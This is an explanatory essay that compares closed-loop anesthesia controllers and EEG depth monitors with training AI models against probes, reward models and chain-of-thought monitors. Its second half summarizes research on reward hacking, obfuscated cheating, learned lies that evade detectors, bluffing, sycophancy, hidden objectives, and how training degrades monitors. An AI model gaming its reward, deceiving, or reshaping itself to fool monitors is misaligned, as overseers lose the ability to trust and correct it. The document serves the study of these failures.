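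Educators are now trying to standardize EEG teaching for anesthetists. *Consensus document on electroencephalography education in anaesthesiology* lists skills that a panel of experts wants every anesthetist to have, including troubleshooting the equipment and recognizing how different drugs change the raw EEG. In *Introducing the Safe Brain Initiative's EEG boot camp for anaesthesia*, von Dincklage, Helfrich and colleagues (2025) offer a standard course.

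### Spectrograms and open algorithms against a single number

Emery Brown, an anesthesiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital and MIT, has argued for years that the indices are the wrong tool. In *White-Box Algorithms Could Invite More EEG-Based Monitoring In The OR* (Borfitz, 2021), he objects that anesthesiologists have to accept the number blindly because the formula is proprietary. The indices also treat all drugs alike, although each class of drug produces its own EEG pattern, and they don't adequately account for age. Brown would rather start from what physiologists know about how a drug changes the brain's rhythms and show those rhythms to the anesthesiologist.

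Brown, the bioengineer Patrick Purdon and their colleagues trained algorithms of this kind on more than 33,000 two-second pieces of EEG from seven healthy volunteers, who received rising doses of propofol until they stopped responding to a simple request. The best three algorithms correctly predicted unconsciousness in three other volunteers. They also did well in 27 surgical patients on propofol and only slightly worse in 17 on sevoflurane.

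Publishing an algorithm does not make it accurate. Brown's volunteers could respond to requests, so they were not paralyzed, and their muscle activity probably disappeared as they lost consciousness, just as it did when the BIS was calibrated. An algorithm trained on such data could learn the same false cue if it uses high frequencies. If the algorithm is published, outsiders can test for this by running it on the recordings of paralyzed volunteers. Testing the BIS this way required copying its software off a circuit board. Brown's claim that accidental waking would be "virtually impossible" with EEG monitoring goes well beyond this evidence. Brown and Purdon also have a commercial interest, because they founded PASCALL Systems, a company that aims to automate anesthesia using the EEG.

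The reasons for using a single number are mostly practical. An anesthetist with a bleeding patient can read a number at a glance, and a number can set off an alarm when nobody is looking at the screen. The trials in which monitoring reduced remembered awareness tested the BIS, and no trial of comparable size has tested a spectrogram for that purpose. Berger-Estilita's 2026 article also defends imprecise numbers in general. A heart rate of 90 may be too high, too low or fine, depending on the patient, but heart rate is still worth measuring.

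The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a monitor can show both the index and the EEG it is computed from. Masimo's newest monitor, which received European approval in 2026, displays an index computed with AI beside four live waveforms, according to G-MedTech's *Masimo Receives CE Mark for AI-Powered smartSedLine Brain Function Monitor*. The separate argument for publishing the index's formula seems much stronger than the argument for keeping it secret. When a controller gives the drugs automatically, the waveform on the screen helps only if a trained person looks at it.

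### What professional bodies recommend

*Electroencephalography* reports that in 2016 the anesthetists' association of Great Britain and Ireland recommended depth monitors for patients who receive intravenous anesthesia and a paralyzing drug. International standards from the World Health Organization and the WFSA, issued in 2018, suggest monitoring brain function under general anesthesia, especially in patients at risk of awareness or delirium. *Substance-dependent EEG during recovery from anesthesia and optimization of monitoring* (Lipp, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) notes that the European society's guidelines on delirium also recommend EEG monitoring.

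Depth monitors are still not generally required. Berger-Estilita and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most guidelines recommend them only in selected settings, at best, while requiring heart and breathing monitors for everyone. They call this a double standard, because regulators clear pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, based on accuracy, without proof that they save lives. The comparison is fair but limited, because laboratories can check an oximeter's readings against blood samples but can't test blood to find out whether a paralyzed patient is awake.

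Most of these recommendations cover paralyzed patients, for whom reading the waveform matters most because paralysis can lower the index.

### Safeguards when a controller sets the dose

An automated system needs some of these checks built in. The most common is a dose limit that applies regardless of the index value, as in Liu's controller.

A more ambitious safeguard is to detect faults in the sensor, either by adding a second sensor or by calculating what the first one should read. Casteleiro-Roca, Calvo-Rolle and colleagues (2017) calculated the expected reading in *Hybrid Intelligent System to Perform Fault Detection on BIS Sensor During Surgeries*. They collected 42,788 samples from 50 patients during the maintenance phase, sorted them into groups with similar behavior, and fitted a separate model to each group. The models predict the BIS from the propofol infusion rate and the EMG.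 If the measured value is too far from the prediction, the system gives a warning so that the anesthetist or controller can ignore the reading.

This would work in only one of the two invented cases. After ketamine, the propofol rate and EMG are unchanged, so the models would predict an index near 45. The monitor reads 70, and the system correctly gives a warning. With the loose line, the pump shows its usual rate and the EMG is low, so the models would again predict about 45. The monitor also reads 45, so the system gives no warning, even though the prediction and the reading are both wrong, for different reasons.

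If the index instead rose to 70 as the patient with the loose line woke up, the system would give the same warning as it did for ketamine. A controller that discarded the reading would lose the only sign of trouble. Casteleiro-Roca and colleagues recognize that a mismatch can come from the patient rather than the sensor, and want the clinician to check. That seems better than letting the controller discard the reading by itself. The method also assumes a constant low dose of remifentanil, and a patient unusually sensitive or resistant to propofol could trigger the warning repeatedly.

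A second, independent signal would help more. Another forehead EEG is a bad choice, for the reason Schüler's replays showed. No single signal would cover both the loose line and ketamine. A sensor that confirmed the flow of drug into the vein would catch the loose line at once, and a record of every drug given, which the controller could read, would help with ketamine.

If the signal disappears, the controller can fall back to a fixed dose. A dose that the anesthetist set in advance would be safer than the controller's latest dose. For example, if a falsely low index had led the controller to give too little propofol and the electrodes then fell off, continuing the latest dose would preserve the error, and the anesthetist would no longer have an index reading to question. AsisTIVA instead raises its propofol target when it loses the signal.

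### The FDA's guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers most of these points in non-binding guidance for manufacturers. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) distinguishes the *controlled variable*, which a device is meant to control, from the *feedback variable*, which its sensor measures. These correspond to the hidden state and the readout. FDA recommends that manufacturers establish how well the feedback variable reflects the controlled variable across the patients the device is meant for. For anesthesia guided by EEG, it mentions the effects of paralyzing drugs, electric scalpels and movement. It also warns that a sensor accurate enough for a stand-alone monitor may not be accurate enough to control a pump.

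Its recommendations include:

- upper and lower limits on the dose, and limits on how fast it can change
- detection of sensor faults, with a backup sensor or a fallback mode
- a message to the user when the device has been at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its target
- a display of how much drug the device is giving now and has given before
- a log of doses, changes of mode and human interventions

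Displaying past doses addresses a problem that the earlier faulty sensor example also showed. The FDA points out that a device can keep a reading stable by changing the treatment, so an alarm that would have sounded under manual care never sounds, and the patient gets worse without anyone noticing.

The FDA also lists ways supervision can fail. Users may believe an automated device without checking it (*automation bias*), monitor it less often because they don't expect errors (*complacency*), lose track of the patient's condition, or forget how to do the job by hand. Human override is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. An anesthetist who sees the index stay at 50 for three hours has little reason to intervene, and their main source of information may be the same index the controller uses.

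### Which systems have approval

Japan has approved anesthesia control software from Nihon Kohden that uses the BIS and sets the doses of propofol, remifentanil and the paralyzing drug rocuronium. A health ministry committee recommended approval in August 2022, when no other country had licensed the software. Nagata and colleagues tested the same system under the name AsisTIVA.

Borfitz reported in 2021 that the FDA had not approved any system for dispensing anesthetics automatically. The agency has since approved GE HealthCare's End-tidal Control software, which Medical Device Network says has been available in Europe since 2010. The software adjusts the machine to hold the anesthetic gas in the patient's breath at a target the anesthetist chooses. Because it responds to a measured drug concentration, it has the same strengths and weaknesses as a gas alarm. As of late 2026, no controller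 that doses by EEG seems to have FDA approval. The status of EasyTIVA and CLADS outside research is harder to establish.

The *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022), from Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), records that reviewers asked Nihon Kohden whether other drugs might affect the BIS and lead to an overdose or underdose. The company replied that this should not happen in principle, because the software would give less propofol if another painkiller lowered the BIS.

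That answer depends on the BIS being right. If the painkiller lowers the index more than it deepens the anesthesia, reducing the propofol causes an underdose. PMDA accepted that the immediate risk was low, but found no evidence that the software could keep the dose appropriate with drugs not used in the trial. It told the company to warn users of this and advise them to monitor the patient carefully.

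The company's plan for manual override has a similar gap. It lists four kinds of failure: lost data from the patient monitors, lost data from the pumps, a fault in the software or computer, and a broken pump or monitor. In each case a message or an alarm alerts the anesthetist. The list does not include a working monitor that displays a plausible but false number, which would trigger no message.

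PMDA approved the software on the condition that only trained anesthesiologists use it and that they follow guidelines from their professional societies. The approved use excludes heart surgery, pregnancy and the sickest patients. PMDA also required a name change, because "robotic anesthesia" could suggest that the product replaces the anesthesiologist. It also required a survey of the software in ordinary use, with 150 patients over four years and eight months. The company chose that sample size to have a good chance of seeing at least one case of any problem that affects 5% of patients. Awareness with recall affects only one or two patients per thousand, so the survey would most likely include no cases, even if the software doubled the rate.

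## AI systems trained on readouts of internal states

A language model that gives a false answer may lack the correct information, or it may have it and misreport it. The answer alone doesn't show which, so researchers look for evidence inside the model or in its written reasoning. Some have begun to train models on that evidence, much as a closed-loop controller uses the bispectral index to set the propofol dose.

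### What corresponds to what

The hidden state is what a model believes or aims at, meaning the information and goals that actually drive its output. Training takes the place of the controller. It adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, in order to raise a score. The readout can be any of three things:

- A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception, from a model's *activations*, the values its network computes while it processes text.
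- The *chain of thought* is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A person or another model can check it for signs of a plan to cheat.
- A *reward model* is a network that predicts how much people would like an answer.

The probe is most similar to the BIS. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, as the BIS formula does with features of the EEG, and developers chose the weights in both to match labeled examples. The reward model fits the comparison least well because it uses only the answer and is a proxy for people's preferences rather than for a state of the model. But it gave researchers an early way to measure how a learned proxy fails under training.

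### The four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization itself breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. A constant sensor offset is not a Goodhart effect by that definition, because the index would be wrong whether or not a controller used it.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing high proxy values also means choosing lucky noise. If both are normally distributed around zero, the expected goal is

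expected goal = proxy × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))

If the noise in a score has a third as much variance as the goal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is only 3 points better on average. In anesthesia, ordinary scatter in the EEG index similarly means that some patients with a reading of 50 are more lightly anesthetized than the reading indicates.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. The BALANCED trial comes close to this because its deeper target pushed patients onto the flat part of the index's dose curve, where a large increase in anesthetic vapor lowered the reading only slightly.

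In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between goal and proxy. Some interventions act on an intermediate step. For example, a paralyzing drug removes the muscle activity that normally helps raise the index on waking. The EEG classifiers that had learned muscle activity failed for the same reason. Another version, *metric manipulation*, changes the proxy directly, as a teacher does by altering grades, or as an anesthetist would by giving ketamine to raise a low index to 50. In practice, anesthetists give both drugs for other reasons, so the broken link is a side effect of treatment, not a result of optimizing the index.

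*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. None of the documented anesthesia cases fits, because a patient's brain gains nothing from a good reading. The nearest case is the hypothetical anesthetist who is graded on time on target and uses ketamine to raise the grade. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a cobra effect, after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them.

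These categories do not show how much harm to expect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) says they separate the cases but do not fully formalize the problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a simple model in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough (the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values. A proxy can therefore look good in ordinary cases and still be harmful to maximize.

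### Reward models: improvement, then decline

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can be optimized against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score for its answers.

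They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept improving. The curves fit simple formulas:

best-of-n: R = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

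R is the gain in gold score, and d is the distance from the starting model, defined as the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The best-of-n formula came from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000.

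Larger proxies and more training data made the decline less severe. The larger of two language models did not exploit the proxy more than the smaller one. A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, as training produces answers unlike any used to train the proxy. Regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise would slow the gains but never reverse them. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects because their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but that reasoning does not apply to today's far more capable models.

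The experiment may also understate the problem. The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgment, so the study cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with the smaller proxies. Such errors are plausible because all the models were built on the same architecture.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to them, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao's group varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for it. Such a law would help developers decide when to stop optimizing, since they can't see the peak without a gold score.

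### Penalizing bad intentions in written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that models depend on written reasoning in this way on sufficiently difficult tasks, and warns that changes to the training reward could make the reasoning less readable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, call readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

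*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. The monitor penalized any reasoning that revealed a plan to *reward hack*, or earn the reward without doing the task properly. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, but the model still cheated, a problem researchers call obfuscated reward hacking. Baker's group could identify it because they had a separate record of when the model cheated and did not train on that record.

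### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave asked when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it only teaches the model to evade detection. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, one truthful answer and one deceptive answer, meaning one that the background directly contradicts. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer denies an incident recorded in the company's log.

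The experiment had four steps:

1. Fit a probe to the activations of a language model, using 5% of the examples with their true labels.
2. Run the probe on the remaining answers and assign rewards: 2 for a lie that the probe misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it catches.
3. Turn the rewards into simulated human preferences and train a model on them.
4. Ask GPT-4o which of the trained model's new answers are deceptive. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

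The rewards represent reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector flags it. The study compared two training methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favors those that score above the group's average. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of trying out its own.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector catches | Deceptive answers after training |
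|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

If the detector caught lies at random with probability t, the average reward for lying would be

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if t is below one third. When t is 57%, random lying would earn 0.29. The model trained with that detector still lied in 93% of its answers, so its lies cannot have been a random sample. Training had favored lies that the detector missed.

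The models became honest under three conditions. A detector that caught more than about 90% of lies left too few successful ones to learn from. DPO gave the model little chance to discover which lies would go undetected, and kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates. A strong KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, weak penalties led to about 90% undetected deception, and strong ones brought deception close to zero. This fits the finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping, because here the model started out honest.

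The detector's scores still contained useful information about the deceptive model. Most of that model's lies scored below the detector's cutoff, but many of these still scored well above truthful answers. A lower cutoff would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. Similarly, an awake, paralyzed volunteer's index often stayed above the surgical range even after falling far below its waking value.

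These results come from one dataset, simulated reviewers and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether they would hold for much larger models. Probes tend to be more accurate on larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed.

### Probes as training signals in 2026

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the probe always read the original model, so training could change only the text. More recent experiments also let training change the activations that the probe reads. If z is the probe's score and π is the probability that the model writes a given text, the effect of the weights on the average score has two parts:

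∇E[z] = E[z ∇ log π] + E[∇z]

The log π term changes which texts the model writes, while the ∇z term changes the activations, and therefore the score, for a given text. Developers can leave out the ∇z term by treating the score as a plain reward. If they keep it, training can improve the score without improving the behavior, just as an anesthetist who wanted a better score could get one by giving ketamine.

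In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models directly against probes, using them as the only alignment signal, along with a KL penalty. The models initially answered harmful requests readily. When the probe stayed fixed, the training loss from the probe fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially.

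They also trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model against deception probes. The honesty test checked whether the model's answers under pressure contradicted beliefs it had stated earlier. With continuously updated probes, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with no loss of general ability. The improved answers were coherent and often challenged a false premise in the question.

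The harmfulness results were less clear-cut because the trained models almost never refused outright and a large share of their answers were garbled. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The probe identified what the models should avoid, but not what a good answer would be.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes directly in reinforcement learning. In the main experiment, a model had to combine numbers to reach a target. The target was also in a file the model was told not to open, so it could earn full reward by cheating or by solving the task honestly. Ordinary training raised the cheating rate from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, cheating almost disappeared and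 honest solutions rose to between 96% and 98%. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, although the model had not trained on them. Replacing the probe with a random direction had no effect, so the improvement depended on what the probe measured.

They then tested whether the original probe still worked. The table gives its accuracy on the number task and the probability that it ranks a harmful answer above a safe one. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both.

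| Task | Before training | Score used only as a reward | Training also acts through the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 |

Using the score only as a reward mostly preserved the probe's usefulness. Letting training act through the score made the probe nearly useless on the number task, even though the cheating had stopped. In a longer run on harmful answers, the original probe fell to 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than safe ones. Newly fitted probes could still read the property in every case, scoring 0.97 to 0.98 on the number task and 0.83 to 0.87 on harmful answers, even after the long run.

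Libon and colleagues found that a frozen probe fails, while Fel and colleagues got some of their best results from a frozen reader. These findings are compatible because the two groups froze different things. Libon's group froze only the probe while the network under it kept changing. Fel's group froze a copy of the whole network and had it read the trained model's text, so training could not alter the reader. Freezing the whole reader protects the readout but does not guarantee good behavior. With extended training, the models in Fel's study produced long moralizing passages and repeated refusals, which scored as harmless. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read an unchanged network, and when the detector was too weak, most of the answers were still lies.

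In another 2026 experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes in reinforcement learning on coding tasks where models could cheat. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports that a probe for that kind of task, refitted after training, still separated cheating from honest code, but refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. A property that researchers can read in one setting may not be the one that matters in another, just as an EEG index fitted to propofol can misread the effects of ketamine.

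### Models whose true state is known

Researchers could interpret these experiments only because they could check the readout against independent evidence. They could tell from a log whether the model had opened the forbidden file, and from the background information whether an answer was false. The awake, paralyzed volunteers allowed the same kind of check on the EEG index, because researchers already knew they were conscious.

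Bottman and Oblomkov made the truth available by construction. A small language model received a set of facts and rules and had to say whether a given conclusion followed, which a computer can determine exactly. The training reward paid an amount b for the unproved answer "derivable" and r for "underivable" with a correct certificate. If the model produces a correct certificate with probability p, being honest about an underivable case pays more when

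p r > b

Their main model began with p = 0.77, so r had to be at least 1.3 times b. When r/b was well below 1.3, training made the model answer "derivable" almost every time, which they call bluffing.

They had fitted a probe before training and did not use it in the reward. In ten models that had learned to bluff, the probe still ranked true cases above false ones with a probability of 0.92 to 0.99. But its scores had shifted, so at the original cutoff it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable cases as derivable, matching the models' false answers. A developer who looked only at these classifications would have missed most of the bluffs, although the scores still contained the information needed to detect them.

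Cases with a known answer are harder to construct for goals than for facts. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden objective and then tested whether auditors could find it. Because the researchers had chosen the objective, they could check the auditors' conclusions against it.

It is unclear how far such results apply to ordinary models. A single failure in a constructed model proves that a readout *can* be wrong, as one awake volunteer with an index of 44 did for the BIS, but it doesn't show how often the readout is wrong in models that acquired their goals by accident. An objective that researchers trained in deliberately may leave a stronger and more distinct trace than one that emerged gradually. If so, an audit method that works on the constructed model could fail on an ordinary one. The awake volunteers were limited stand-ins for surgical patients in a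 similar way, because they had received no anesthetic.

Fel and colleagues studied a trait that nobody had deliberately planted. During a standard stage of training, a model became more sycophantic, meaning quicker to give up a correct answer when a user objected. An AI judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the training examples. Discouraging the model from relying on an internal "sycophancy" direction prevented the increase, and a newly fitted probe could still detect the trait perfectly afterwards. This suggests that the methods are not limited to artificial cases. But developers can easily test for sycophancy by objecting to the model's answers, while a concealed goal may not appear in any test they think to run.

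The claim that a property "stays readable" is also narrower than it might seem. Libon and colleagues refitted probes on labeled examples like those used in training, and Fel and colleagues had the trained networks read text from the original model or other sources. These tests show that the network still distinguishes known lies or known cheating from honest text, but not that a probe would recognize a new kind of lie that the trained model came up with. Showing that would require labels for the new lies, which nobody has for an ordinary model.

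### Whether to train on readouts at all

Some researchers want to keep readouts of internal states out of training entirely so that the readouts can still be used as a test. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on such readouts "the most forbidden technique".

If half of all models are deceptive, and a probe flags 90% of the deceptive ones and 10% of the honest ones, a model that passes has a 90% chance of being honest. If developers then train every model until it passes, passing no longer distinguishes honest models from deceptive ones. The training may have made more of the models honest, but developers can't use the probe to confirm it. Closed-loop anesthesia has the same problem when researchers judge a controller by the index that it controls.

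Supporters of training on readouts reply that every training method already optimizes some proxy, usually how good the answer looks, and that a model can learn to look good by that measure too. Internal readouts might help with things that answers do not reveal, such as whether a model solved a problem for the right reason, but this information prevents no harm if developers never act on it. Goodfire, the company where Fel's group works, argues for using interpretability tools to control what a model learns from each piece of data, an approach it calls intentional design. It has a commercial interest in the idea. Cundy and Gleave think that optimizing against a monitor is generally unwise, but they expect developers to do it anyway because human review is expensive, so they would rather find out when it is safe.

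People on both sides also disagree about whether to refit the probe during training. Libon and colleagues found that refitting made their method work. Work on reward models also supports refitting. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k stages, with a new proxy at each stage, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Those against refitting worry that doing it repeatedly keeps up the pressure wherever the property is still readable, until no simple probe can find it. This did not happen in the 2026 experiments, but their runs lasted at most a few hundred updates, and training a leading model takes far more optimization.

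The evidence seems too favorable for a complete ban on research. Several results show that training on a readout can improve behavior, and that some designs damage the readout much less than others. These results don't justify using the same readout afterwards as proof that the model is safe. A developer who trains on a probe should keep other evidence out of training to check the model, preferably evidence that doesn't come from the same activations, because a second probe could fail for the same reason as the first. Cundy and Gleave likewise recommend a separate monitor that isn't used for labeling.

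Developers still optimize against a held-back monitor if they use it to check many training runs and keep only those that pass, though much less intensively than if they trained on it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference from anesthesia control is that training changes the network the probe reads. When an anesthesia controller changes the drug concentration, the index may respond misleadingly, but the patient's brain does not adapt to produce a better number.

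Training can make a probe less reliable even when nobody trains on its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The score of a probe fitted before training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so about half of the loss remained after refitting. In anesthesia, this would be as if each operation changed how the patient's EEG related to consciousness, so that the monitor needed recalibrating every time.

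A controller also steers the index toward a set point instead of an extreme. Training usually maximizes or minimizes a score, and extremal Goodhart is most dangerous under that kind of optimization. KL penalties and early stopping limit the optimization from outside, somewhat like the maximum and minimum drug concentrations in Liu's controller.

The causes of a misleading EEG index are few and well known, and the patient's chart records when ketamine or a paralyzing drug was given. A training run makes a very large number of small changes to a model's weights. The developer has a complete record of these changes, but there is no catalog of how each one affects a probe, so the developer usually can't tell which ones matter.

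Finally, anesthetists can sometimes check for awareness by asking a patient to squeeze an unparalyzed hand. Neither the controller nor the monitor has shaped that response. Researchers can also ask a model what it believes, as Libon's honesty test does, but training has changed the weights that produce the answer. If training rewarded a particular answer to that question, asking it again would not be an independent check.

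In other ways, AI researchers have the easier job. Few people will volunteer to be paralyzed while awake, and an anesthetist cannot repeat an operation on the same patient to find out what the index missed. An AI developer can save a copy of a model before training, give the old and new versions the same thousand texts, and compare every activation. If a probe has failed, the developer can go back to the saved copy and train it differently.
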